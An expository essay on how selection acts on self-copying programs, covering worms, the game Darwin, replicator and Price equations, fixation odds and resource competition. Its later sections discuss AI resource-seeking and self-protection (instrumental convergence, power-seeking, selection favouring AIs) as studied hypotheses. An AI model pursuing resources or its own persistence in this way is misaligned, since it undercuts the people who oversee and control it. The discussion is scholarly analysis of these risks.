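# Competition among self-copying programs: whether it requires intelligence, and how selection acts on code nobody designed

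## The question and the words it depends on

A self-copying program, when it runs, writes another working copy of itself into a computer's memory or onto another machine. Computer worms do this, and so do programs that researchers have written since the 1950s to study evolution. If the copies differ in ways that affect how many further copies each one makes, the population shifts over time toward those that make more copies. People describe this shift as a contest with winners and losers, which raises the question of whether anything in the process has to be intelligent.

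The smallest case needs two programs, A and B, and a computer whose memory has 1,000 slots, each holding a copy of one or the other. Each program repeatedly writes a copy of itself into a random slot, over whatever was there. A takes 10 seconds per copy and B takes 11. A copy that lands on its own type leaves the counts unchanged, so only copies that land on the other type matter. On average, As overwrite eleven Bs for every ten As that Bs overwrite, whether A fills most of the memory or a small part of it. Starting from an even split, B almost certainly disappears. Neither program contains any code about the other or detects that memory is full, and no operator compares the two.

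When memory is full, the programs compete in the ordinary sense, because each new A that lands on a B replaces it. But the sorting does not depend on a shortage of space. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If their division times differ, natural selection is already occurring. The same is true of the two programs when memory has room to spare. If one A and one B start in an empty memory and every copy keeps copying itself, there are 2,048 As and 1,024 Bs after 110 seconds. A's share has risen from a half to two thirds, although B has never lost a copy.

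### Three conditions for evolution

Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. For programs, the requirements are copying, heritable variation and differences in success. Lehman, Clune and colleagues use a nearly identical list from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), and add that evolution needs no particular molecule or physical medium.

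Neither list includes life, genes or minds. Each condition concerns a relation between things and their copies, whatever produces that relation. Lewontin observed that a population would evolve whether the resemblance between parent and offspring came from genes, from other material in the cell or from culture. He also described experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group on bare RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. The experimenters mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Nothing in the tube was alive or had a mind, but copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster. One mutant had an advantage only in the presence of a substance that hinders RNA synthesis. With the substance, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes.

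A population can meet all three conditions (variation, heredity and differences in success) and still not change. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) collects several such cases. In one, individuals of medium height leave the most offspring, but enough of those offspring are short or tall to restore the previous generation's mix of heights. Godfrey-Smith also corrected Lewontin's third principle, arguing that offspring need not resemble their parents in success as long as they resemble them in the trait that causes it. These problems do not arise in the two-program case, because the copies are exact and one type is always faster. When inheritance is less exact, change is likely but not guaranteed.

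### Terms

A *replicator* is anything that is copied, by itself or by something else, and whose own make-up affects how often that happens. Philosophers of biology often distinguish the thing that passes on its structure from the thing that interacts with the environment, which David Hull called the "interactor" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). In a self-copying program, one piece of code usually fills both roles. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution doesn't require replicators in the strict sense, because offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. Computers copy so exactly that using the stricter term causes few problems here.

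A *variant* is one heritable version of a program together with all the copies that share it, so the two-program computer holds two variants however many programs are running. *Fitness* is the expected number of copies a variant leaves per round, for each copy already present, in a given environment. The definition includes "per round" because counting offspring alone misses differences in how fast variants reproduce. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but the faster type multiplies by 2 each day and the slower one by √2, or about 1.41.

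*Selection* is the change in variants' shares that results from differences in their rates of copying and survival. Shares can also change by luck, which is not selection. The *ordering effect* is the lasting, non-random make-up that selection produces, such as a memory full of A where there had been a mixture.

A *fitness function* is a score that a person writes to decide which variants leave copies. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a walking gait for a legged robot and scores each candidate controller by how far the robot gets before it falls. The controllers that take the robot farthest supply the next generation. Where nobody has written a score, success at copying depends on the environment, and this is called *implicit fitness*. A *digital organism*, a program that copies itself, mutates and competes inside a simulated computer, has implicit fitness.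 Its line lasts if it obtains the processor time and storage that copying takes.

In the *breeder setting*, people choose which variants leave copies, while in the *ecosystem setting* nobody chooses and variants spread by their own success. Godfrey-Smith holds that the distinction between artificial and natural selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and the arithmetic of how variants' shares of the population change is the same in both settings. The practical difference is control, since a breeder who dislikes the results can change how variants are scored.

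*Brittleness* is the tendency of code to stop working when it changes at random. *Intelligence* here means modelling the environment and choosing actions by their predicted results. A chess program that looks several moves ahead has some intelligence in this sense, but a program that writes itself into random slots has none, however well it spreads. *Evolvable AI* refers to AI systems that are copied with heritable differences affecting how widely they spread. These replicators may have a good deal of intelligence.

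### Three places where intelligence could be needed

"Does competition require intelligence?" can be a question about the program, namely whether a replicator must model its surroundings or foresee anything to displace a rival. Program A neither modeled its surroundings nor foresaw anything.

The question can also be whether whoever or whatever does the selecting must be intelligent. A horse breeder pairs the fastest animals in order to get faster foals. In the full memory, the closest thing to a selector is the rule that a new copy overwrites an old one, and that rule has no goal.

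The question can also be about origins, that is, whether someone intelligent must have built the first copier or the environment in which it copies itself. The two-program case doesn't show that intelligence is unnecessary in this sense, because a person wrote A and B, and other people built the computer. Spiegelman's RNA has the same weakness, since the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the ingredients.

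Answering one of these three questions does not answer the others. Horses do not plan their own breeding, but breeders do, and nobody designed the first horse. A computer worm may have an author who planned every line, yet spread with no model of the network and no one choosing among its copies. Much disagreement about whether software can evolve "by itself" arises because people are thinking of different questions among the three.

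### Copying without evolving

Once A has filled the memory, the population stops changing, because copies of A can only overwrite identical copies. There has been competition, selection and an ordering effect, but no differences remain for selection to act on. A program that copies itself perfectly cannot produce new ones, so it competes without adapting. The population can keep changing only if copying occasionally introduces errors that later copies inherit. Most such errors will break the program, because code is brittle, and some will have no effect. A rare error might produce a program that copies itself in 9 seconds, which would then replace A as A replaced B.

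*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-20th century, separates "standard-replicators", which can only copy themselves, from "evo-replicators", which can also evolve. The geneticist Lionel Penrose built a clear example of a standard-replicator in 1957. He cut two types of wooden block that could hook together in either of two orders, and laid them loose in a channel. Shaking the channel alone never linked them. If he first added a linked pair as a seed, loose blocks that struck it linked up, always in the same order as the seed. Seeds of opposite order might compete for loose blocks, but neither could turn into anything else.

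Heritable errors do not guarantee complexity, either. Nils Aall Barricelli, who in 1953 ran the first experiments in artificial evolution on a computer, had begun with numbers on graph paper. A number n copied itself n squares to the left or right, depending on its sign, and when two numbers copied into the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The population adapted until it reached a stable state, but Barricelli was disappointed and wrote that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". Self-reproducing groups of numbers, and parasites among them, appeared only after he changed the rules so that a number needed a helper nearby to copy itself. The three conditions lead to sorting, but whether sorting produces anything complex depends on what the replicators are made of and the environment they copy in.

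### From von Neumann's lectures to the game Darwin

The theory of self-copying machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on it at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He wanted to explain how living things can produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and more complicated ones over many generations, when a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. His design, which existed only on paper, had three parts. A constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a control unit runs the two in turn. When this assembly is given a description of itself, the control unit has the copier duplicate the description. The constructor then builds a new assembly from one copy, which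 it uses up, and the control unit attaches the remaining copy to the new assembly and releases them together. If the copier makes one extra description, the parent keeps its own and can start again. The whole machine reproduces, although none of its parts can do so alone and the control unit has no creative ability.

Von Neumann saw that copying alone was too weak a standard for self-reproduction, because growing crystals would meet it and nobody counts them as self-reproducing in the interesting sense. He proposed to require also that the machine can undergo changes that its offspring inherit, and he worked through the effects of a random change. A change in the constructor, copier or control unit usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the part of the description that covers those three leaves the machine working but its offspring sterile. If the description also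 includes some additional device, a change to that part passes harmlessly to the offspring and later generations. He concluded that most random changes are lethal, which is an early statement of brittleness. Selection could act on the additional device only if it affected how many copies the machine leaves, and his sketch does not include such an effect. He also did not explain how the first such machine arose, but he remarked that if one ever arose by some "peculiar accident" there would soon be many, given reasonable surroundings.

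One day in August 1961, Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories invented a game in which self-copying programs competed in a shared memory. Douglas McIlroy wrote a program to enforce the rules that night, and play began soon after on an IBM 7090. *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), a transcribed letter by Vyssotsky, McIlroy and Robert Morris, describes the rules. Each player's programs formed a species, and all the species shared a stretch of memory, usually 10,000 locations. A program could probe a location, kill whatever occupied it, or claim free space for a copy of itself. If it probed one of an enemy's protected locations, control passed to the enemy. The player whose species outlasted the others won. The smallest program that could do all three things had about 30 instructions, but McIlroy won a few rounds with a 15-instruction program that could only probe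 and kill.

In *Darwin* the programs did the copying and people did nearly all of the adapting. After each game everyone could read everyone's code, so players could alter their strategies "in an intelligent fashion" for the next one. Morris's winning program, 44 locations long, was a partial exception. When it found the edge of an enemy, it attacked a location a small number of places further in. If the attack succeeded, it kept that number for its next victim, and if it hit a protected location, it changed the number when it next got control. New copies started with a number that had worked. A heritable trait therefore varied and affected success within a single game without any player changing the code. The program simply repeated what had worked and had no model of its enemies. When several of Morris's species with different protection met, their populations rose and fell in rotation,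 because growth at one rival's expense exposed a species to another. His program also ended the game after a couple of weeks. *Darwin* later inspired Core War, and Art Electronic Media's *Darwin (programming game)* traces the line on to Tierra, a system in which copying errors, rather than players, supplied new variants.

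## How selection sorts a population when nobody chooses

In *Darwin*, players revised their programs between games. When nobody does this, the population's makeup depends on how many copies each variant leaves. A short calculation converts those numbers into shares and shows which variant is taking over and how fast.

### The replicator equation

Suppose that time passes in rounds. In each round every program writes some copies of itself and then disappears, so that only the copies carry over. A variant with n programs and fitness w has n × w programs one round later. The whole population goes from N programs to N × w̄, where w̄ is the mean fitness, the average over all the programs present. Dividing the first number by the second gives the variant's new share of the population, x′, in terms of its old share, x:

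x′ = x × w / w̄

Under the discrete replicator equation, a variant's share of the population grows if its fitness exceeds the mean and shrinks if its fitness is below the mean. When memory can't hold all the new copies and the surplus disappears at random, every variant loses the same fraction on average, so that fraction cancels out of the equation. The effect of a faster processor also cancels out if it speeds up every variant equally.

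A variant that copies 5% faster than its only rival has a fitness of 1.05 to the rival's 1. If it starts with 0.1% of a full memory, its odds (its share divided by the rival's) start at 1 to 999. The odds grow by a factor of 1.05 each round, because mean fitness divides both shares and cancels out. The variant reaches half the memory when 1.05^t = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln 1.05, or about 142 rounds. The odds take about as long again to reach 999 to 1, so the variant holds 99.9% of the memory after about 283 rounds.

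| Round | Share of the faster variant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 11.6% |
| 150 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 94.5% |
| 250 | 99.5% |

After 50 rounds the variant is still hard to notice, but between rounds 100 and 200 it grows from an eighth of the memory to nearly all of it. Its advantage stays at 5% throughout. The takeover looks sudden because the variant gains share fastest when both variants are common. It gains about 0.005 percentage points per round at the start and 1.2 when the shares are equal. With a 1% advantage the variant would need about 694 rounds to reach half the memory, and with a 10% advantage about 72. Experimenters have also recorded abrupt takeovers in "soups" of random programs.

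Each program of the losing variant writes as many copies in round 283 as in round 1. But memory is full, so the number of copies that fit is 1 / w̄ per program, and w̄ rises from almost exactly 1 to almost 1.05 as the faster variant spreads. By the end, the losing variant shrinks by nearly 5% a round.

Constant fitness is a simplification. In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), each type's fitness can depend on the make-up of the whole population. One example is Morris's species in *Darwin*, whose numbers rose and fell in rotation. The equation still gives each type's share in the next round, but repeating it doesn't always lead to a single winner.

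### The Price equation

The replicator equation follows variants. George Price, working in London around 1970, found an equation that follows the average of any measurable trait:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

z is a program's value for the trait, such as its length or the presence of some instruction, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average from one round to the next. The first term on the right measures selection. It is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when programs with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures change during transmission. Δz is the difference in the trait between a program and the average of its copies, and E is the average over all parents. As Frank (2011) explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, fitness weights this term because a parent that hardly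 reproduces passes on few of its copying errors.

For one step of the same example, let z be 1 for the faster variant and 0 for its rival, so that the average of z is the faster variant's share. When the shares are equal, mean fitness is 1.025. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 0.525 − 1.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125. With exact copying, the second term is zero. The faster variant's share therefore rises by 0.0125 / 1.025 = 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points, which agrees with the replicator equation.

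If 1% of the faster variant's copies come out as the slower type, the second term becomes 0.5 × 1.05 × (−0.01), or −0.00525, and the gain falls to 0.7 points. The faster variant keeps gaining until it holds 79% of the memory, where errors remove as much of its share each round as selection adds. If the error rate is 2.4%, it stops gaining at half the memory.

A similar stalemate occurred in Avida, a system of digital organisms in which programs received large fitness bonuses for performing certain logic operations. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* reports that, by the end of the runs, the operations that evolved had spread to an average of only 84.5% of the population, and none had spread to all of it. The researchers suspected that the cause was the mutation rate, which was 0.85 mutations per program per generation. When they lowered it to 0.5 in 30 further runs,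 the average rose to 90.0%.

If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, its covariance with fitness is the variance in fitness. With exact copying and constant fitnesses, mean fitness therefore rises each round by the variance divided by the mean. At equal shares, mean fitness rises from 1.025 to about 1.0256. Selection gradually uses up the variance. Shalizi (2009) similarly writes in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that selection drives a population toward the peaks of fitness and reduces its diversity.

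*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) records Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield's complaint that the Price equation is a mere tautology, and Frank's reply that this is a strength. The equation does follow from the definitions of its terms, so it can't forecast anything until someone supplies the fitnesses and the error rates. For the same reason, it applies to anything with parents and offspring. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) mentions that economists have used it to model the evolution of firms. The arithmetic is the same with or without a breeder, so the covariance can show that selection is happening, but finding out whether anyone is choosing requires looking at the system itself.

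### A better variant usually disappears

The calculations so far use averages, but a new variant usually starts as a single program, which can leave no copies even if its expected number is 1.05. In the 1,000-slot memory, a share of 0.1% is one program, so the smooth climb in the table is far from certain there.

In 1922, the statistician R. A. Fisher found that a favorable mutation has a substantial chance of disappearing even from a very large population, as Charlesworth (2022) recounts in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*. Fisher assumed that the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when many independent opportunities each have a small chance of success. With a mean of 1.05, the chance of leaving no copies in the first round is e^(−1.05), or about 35%.

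The line can also die out later. Call the probability that it eventually does so q. If the first program leaves k copies, the line dies out only if all k of the lines they found die out, which has probability q multiplied by itself k times. Averaging over the possible values of k gives an equation for q:

q = e^(1.05 × (q − 1))

J. B. S. Haldane realized that a variant with a small advantage s has about a 2s chance of survival. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger 2026) gives a closer approximation, 2s − 8s²/3 + 28s³/9. For s = 0.05 this comes to 9.4%, so a variant that copies 5% faster than everything around it still disappears about nine times in ten. Most of the losses come early, with about half of such lines dying out within two rounds and about 80% within ten.

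The odds are worse in a memory where programs overwrite one another one slot at a time. Biologists call this the Moran process, and Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, state the standard result for it. A single newcomer that copies r times as fast as the other N − 1 members of the population takes over with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

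With r = 1.05 and 1,000 slots, the better variant has a 4.8% chance of taking over, so it disappears about 95 times in 100. Chance plays a larger part because lifetimes vary. About 49% of the time, a rival overwrites the newcomer before it has copied itself once, while a few lucky programs last long enough to leave many copies. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general form of Haldane's rule as 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. That variance is about 1 in the Poisson case and about 2 in the Moran process, so the chance of taking over is about half as large in the Moran process.

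As a variant with an advantage multiplies, its risk of dying out by chance soon becomes small. In the same memory, a variant with a 5% advantage has a 39% chance of taking over once it has 10 copies, 91% at 50 copies and over 99% at 100. A variant that fills 0.1% of a million-slot memory has 1,000 copies, so the 142-round estimate is reliable for it.

Chance can also spread a variant with no advantage. A variant that copies exactly as fast as its rivals takes over with probability 1/N, or one time in a thousand here. Selection is reliable only in large populations. A variant that copies 5% slower has practically no chance of taking over among 1,000 programs, but among 20 it takes over 2.9% of the time, compared with 5% for one that copies as fast as its rivals.

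Luck matters a lot even in a large population if a few parents produce most of the offspring. *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021) describes this skew with a number α, which is lower when the skew is more extreme. For α between 1 and 2, a variant's chance of takeover is proportional to its advantage s raised to the power 1/(α − 1). At α = 1.5 that is s squared, so halving the advantage cuts the chance to a quarter, whereas under Haldane's rule it would only halve the chance. Software could easily have this kind of skew, since one copy that lands on a heavily used server might leave more descendants than thousands of faster copies elsewhere.

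A program can also win without copying faster. Pecho and colleagues studied "replacers", which overwrite their own type only when no rival is available. A single replacer that copies no faster than the residents takes over a population of 1,000 about 2.5% of the time, 25 times as often as an ordinary program with the same copying rate. Replacers gain little from choosing their targets while they are rare, because a random slot would nearly always hold a rival anyway. They gain much more once they are common, and ordinary programs then have almost no chance of displacing them. In large populations with rare mutations, replacers can predominate even if they copy at only about 37% of the residents' rate. A replacer has to distinguish its own type from others, but it can do this with a fixed comparison, without predicting what a rival might do next.

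### When copying errors outrun selection

At an error rate of 1% for the whole program, the faster variant kept most of the memory. The result is different for a long program when the rate is 1% per instruction. If the program has 80 instructions, the chance of an exact copy is 0.99^80, or about 45%. Suppose the original makes W copies for each copy a rival makes. Only about 0.45 × W of them are exact, so the original can hold its place only if W is greater than 1/0.45, or about 2.2. If it copies twice as fast as its rivals, its share still shrinks by at least a tenth every round. If it copies three times as fast, it survives but levels off at about 17% of the population, and the rest are its own faulty descendants.

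The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, the error threshold, in 1971. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics* (2026) expresses it as a requirement that the probability of copying one unit correctly, raised to the power of the length, exceed 1/W. The maximum length is therefore roughly ln W divided by the error rate. For the 5% advantage and an error rate of 1% per instruction, the maximum is four instructions. With that advantage, selection could preserve all 80 instructions only if errors were rarer than about one in 1,600 instructions. Beyond the threshold, programs still copy themselves at different rates, but selection no longer preserves the best sequence. That sequence disappears and the population drifts among the possible sequences, as *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* describes.

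Unlike with loss by chance, a larger population gives hardly any protection against the threshold. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that the threshold exists even in an infinite population. The same review cautions that whether it exists, and where, depends on what mutants are like. Most studies have assumed a "single peak", in which one sequence copies fastest and all others copy at the same lower rate, so no mutation is lethal. *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices* (2014), which uses the same formula for the single-peak case, adds that the threshold is hard to define rigorously.

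The single-peak assumption fits brittle code poorly. Suppose the faster variant and its rival both have 80 instructions, and any error in either produces a dead program. Errors then leave 45% of each variant's copies working. Because the reduction is the same for both, it cancels in the replicator equation, and the faster variant keeps its full 5% advantage. A dead copy may waste space, but it doesn't multiply and crowd out the original.

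Brittleness can also push a population past what Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, call the extinction threshold, beyond which lethal mutations destroy the whole population. In the round-by-round model, a program whose copies are exact 45% of the time must write more than 2.2 copies per round to replace itself, even if it has no rivals.

Bull and colleagues also found that redundancy moves the error threshold. If only 30 of the 80 instructions matter and the rest can change without effect, 74% of copies work as well as the original, and under Eigen's assumptions an advantage of 1.35 is enough for working programs to persist. These figures depend on a high error rate. Ordinary computers copy almost perfectly, so the threshold matters mainly in experiments where researchers add errors on purpose and can set the rate too high for anything useful to last.

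### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Suppose the faster variant also contains a line of text, such as its author's name, that its rival lacks. The text does nothing when the program runs, but the program copies it along with everything else. After 283 rounds, programs containing the text fill 99.9% of the memory. Every program with the text also has the faster copying loop, and vice versa, so the two traits have the same covariance with fitness. The Price equation therefore gives them the same gain per round, which is 1.2 percentage points when the two variants have equal shares.

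The philosopher Elliott Sober provided the standard vocabulary for such cases in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). There is selection *for* a trait when it causes success, and selection *of* things with any trait the successful ones happen to share. He illustrated this with a child's toy in which balls drop through a series of discs with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. In the computer, there is selection for the fast loop, and selection of programs with the author's name in them because the name happens to accompany the loop.

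Covariance can't separate the two, but someone can do so by deleting the name, leaving everything else alone and timing the program. If the speed is the same, the name had no effect on it and was simply copied along with the loop. The name might instead slow copying. If copying time is proportional to length, a name that takes up the space of four instructions in an 80-instruction program makes each copy take 5% longer, which would cancel the advantage of the loop. The name would then spread only if the loop were even faster.

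Biologists call mutations "passengers" when a growing tumor carries them without benefiting from them. *Quantifying Clonal and Subclonal Passenger Mutations in Cancer Evolution* calculates how often such a mutation, arising after growth has begun, ends up in every cell because all the lines without it have died out. The calculation doesn't depend on what the mutation does. When cell deaths run at 72% of births, the first new mutation whose line survives ends up in every cell about 4% of the time. When deaths run at 99% of births, this happens about 60% of the time.

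Even a harmful trait can spread this way. *From Bad to Good* followed mutations in simulated replicators that lowered fitness when they first appeared, and found that some later reached at least 95% of the genotypes in the population. A later mutation in the same lineage can reverse the harm. A trait may therefore be in every program without ever having helped one copy itself, so anyone who assumes that every line of evolved code has a purpose will sometimes be wrong.

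### Sorting without a forecast

Some researchers treat selection as a kind of prediction, which would mean it involves something like intelligence. The replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the two term by term, with a variant's share corresponding to the probability of a hypothesis and its fitness to how probable the hypothesis made the evidence. A statistician who gives a hypothesis a 0.1% chance, and then sees 142 independent pieces of evidence that are each 5% more likely if it is true, ends up close to even odds, just as the faster variant does. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) goes further and equates a type's fitness with how well it predicts its environment.

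The algebra is correct, but it does not show that selection is a form of inference. Shalizi claimed that Bayesian updating is an especially simple case of the replicator equation, in which fitness does not depend on the variants' shares. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) takes up his point and observes that many systems grow in proportion to their size and have their shares rescaled to add up to one, without making any inference. In *Redefining Fitness*, the predictive score is fitness divided by a number that is the same for every type and cancels from the shares. A program that writes itself into random slots has the same score whether or not anyone describes it as predicting the memory, and that description does not give the program a model of anything.

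The replicator equation in its pure form assumes exact copying and a population so large that luck averages out. Haldane's rule assumes a small, steady advantage and offspring numbers that are not too uneven, while Eigen's threshold assumes a particular kind of mutant. The Price equation assumes almost nothing, so using it requires the most outside information. The quantities in these equations are shares, copying rates, error rates and population size, none of which refers to a goal or a forecast. A program that planned ahead might well have a higher w than one that didn't, but its planning would affect the equations only through the number of copies it left.

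## Competing for resources without wanting them

In ecology, two organisms compete when both need a resource in limited supply and one's use of it lowers the other's success. Unlike the everyday sense of the word, this definition doesn't require either organism to want the resource or strive for it. A tall tree competes with the saplings beneath it by shading them. For programs, success means fitness, so two variants compete if one would leave more copies without the other.

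By this definition, A and B don't compete while memory has free space, because B leaves as many copies as it would without A.

### Using up a resource and harming a rival

In exploitation competition, one party uses the resource before the other can. The two don't have to meet, so an animal that feeds by day can compete with one that feeds at night. In interference competition, one party harms the other or keeps it away from the resource. For example, large aphids on cottonwood trees drive smaller ones from the better feeding sites.

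An exploiting program can follow a simple rule, which is to pick a slot at random, write a copy there if the slot is empty, and repeat. Suppose A and B both follow this rule, so neither can overwrite anything. A tries a slot every 10 seconds and B every 11, and a housekeeping routine deletes programs at random, after 100 seconds on average. An A gets about 10 tries in its lifetime, so it leaves one copy on average when one slot in ten is empty. The As multiply until only 100 of the 1,000 slots are empty. A B gets about 9.1 tries and needs 110 empty slots to do the same. With only 100 empty, each B leaves 0.91 copies on average, so the Bs die out even though no A ever overwrites one.

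Ecologists call this outcome competitive exclusion. Two species that depend on the same limited resource cannot both persist at steady numbers. Complete exclusion is rare in natural ecosystems, and it would not happen here either if B had part of the memory to itself.

An interfering program, C, alternates between two steps. It picks a random slot and erases whatever is there, unless it finds a copy of C. Then it picks another slot and writes a copy there if the slot is empty. If each step takes 10 seconds, C gets five tries at copying in its lifetime and needs 200 empty slots to replace itself. A single C among As, with only 100 slots empty, leaves half a copy on average, and its line soon ends. But if Cs fill the memory first, their erasures cut an A's average life from 100 seconds to 20. An A then gets two tries at copying, each with a one-in-five chance of success, and leaves 0.4 copies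 on average. Whichever type fills the memory first therefore keeps the other out, and the dividing point is about 200 Cs and 600 As.

C spends time erasing, and any program can use the slots it clears. The replacers that Pecho and colleagues studied avoid this disadvantage because they remove a rival and make a copy in a single step. Like them, C can recognize its own type without predicting anything.

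One species or program can also reduce another's numbers without sharing a resource with it. After people brought snowshoe hares to Newfoundland, the native arctic hares lost part of their range. One explanation is that the snowshoe hares supported a larger population of lynx, which ate both kinds of hare. Ecologists call this apparent competition. A computer worm that is easy to notice could have the same effect on a less noticeable one by prompting people to install software that removes both.

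### Taking more by planning

A program might take resources because it has worked out that they would be useful. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Nick Bostrom's more general instrumental convergence thesis, stated in 2012, holds that certain intermediate goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Extra computing time, for instance, is useful both for curing a disease and for running a paperclip factory.

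Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the idea in terms of decision trees. The agent assigns a value to each final outcome and always takes the branch with the best expected result. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws these values at random and treats all outcomes alike. Suppose one branch leads to a single outcome, while a second lets the agent choose later among three others. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so the agent takes the second branch three times in four. If more resources keep more options open, the agent will seek them under most randomly drawn goals.

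When each branch offers two outcomes and the branches share none, the same reasoning gives no prediction. Tarsney proves more generally that no convergent goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction, though it is more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. For example, a branch that keeps 999 of 1,000 outcomes open includes the agent's favorite outcome 99.9% of the time.

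This route to resource-seeking requires an agent that has goals, has beliefs about what its actions will lead to, and chooses actions because they serve its goals. The resource must also help with most of the goals the agent might have. Even then, the agent may have reasons to leave the resource alone. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that it is easier to show that a resource is useful than to show that agents will pursue it, and that neither establishes that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree.

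Researchers also disagree about which goals are convergent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that rational agents with randomly selected desires are biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving their current desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them.

### Taking more by selection

Selection can lead programs to take resources without any of those premises. It requires heritable differences in how much of a resource programs take, and variants that take more must leave more copies. If a copying error removes a needless instruction from A, the new variant might try a slot every 9 seconds and take space from A just because it tries more often. Unlike planning, selection requires no intelligence in the program or in whatever does the selecting.

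The premise most likely to fail is that taking more leads to more copies. A variant that seizes memory but doesn't use it for copying gains nothing, and if managing the extra memory slows it down, selection favors a rival that takes less. In Tierra, some parasites needed less memory than their neighbors because they ran the neighbors' copying code. Whoever controls reproduction can also favor variants that take less. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the example of dogs that breeders have selected for obedience and low aggression. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or keep them from breeding.

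A single program that can plan could seek resources because it predicts that they will be useful, even if it has never been copied, whereas selection can act only on copies that differ. Both processes can operate together if programs that plan are copied with heritable differences. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* treats selection as the better-supported source of selfish drives, on the grounds that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are linked.

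### When selection destroys its own resource

Selection can favor a variant that ruins the whole population's supply of a resource, because selection depends on how many copies each variant leaves now. A planner, by contrast, can consider what will happen to the resource later.

Suppose that 1,000 programs fill a memory and share a pool of processor credit, which holds up to 10,000 units. In each round, every program draws credit, writes one copy of itself for every 2 units, and then disappears. Memory has room for only 1,000 copies, so any surplus copies disappear at random. The remaining credit then doubles, up to the pool's limit. A modest program draws 4 units. If all the programs are modest, they use 4,000 units a round, and the remaining 6,000 are enough to refill the pool. A greedy program draws 8 units and writes twice as many copies. If 10 of the programs are greedy at the start,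 and we ignore chance, the population changes as follows:

| Round | Greedy share | Credit in the pool | Credit the programs try to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 4,040 |
| 5 | 24% | 10,000 | 4,977 |
| 6 | 39% | 10,000 | 5,571 |
| 7 | 56% | 8,859 | 6,256 |
| 8 | 72% | 5,207 | 6,885 |
| 9 | 84% | 0 | 7,352 |

For six rounds the pool refills completely, so no problem is visible in its level. In round 8 the programs share out all the remaining credit in proportion to what they try to draw, which leaves nothing to double. In round 9 no program can write a copy, and the memory empties. The greedy variant had twice the fitness of the modest one in every round until then. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when selection drives a population extinct in this way. The replicator equation describes the takeover correctly, but it contains only shares and fitnesses, so it can't show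 that the credit is about to run out.

Selection can end differently if the programs are spread over many computers, each with its own pool. Greedy variants would destroy themselves on some machines while modest ones survived on others, and the modest programs could then move into the empty machines. Whether modest programs persisted would depend on how quickly greedy ones spread to new machines compared with how quickly they used up the old ones.

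A planner that controlled every program and understood the pool would limit the total draw to 5,000 units a round, the most that allows a full pool to refill. Several independent planners would need an agreement to keep to that limit and some way to enforce it, because each could gain by drawing more while the others held back.

Selection can also favor behavior that harms a population without destroying it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, cites an estimate that such killings cause a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made males care for all cubs would soon disappear, because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

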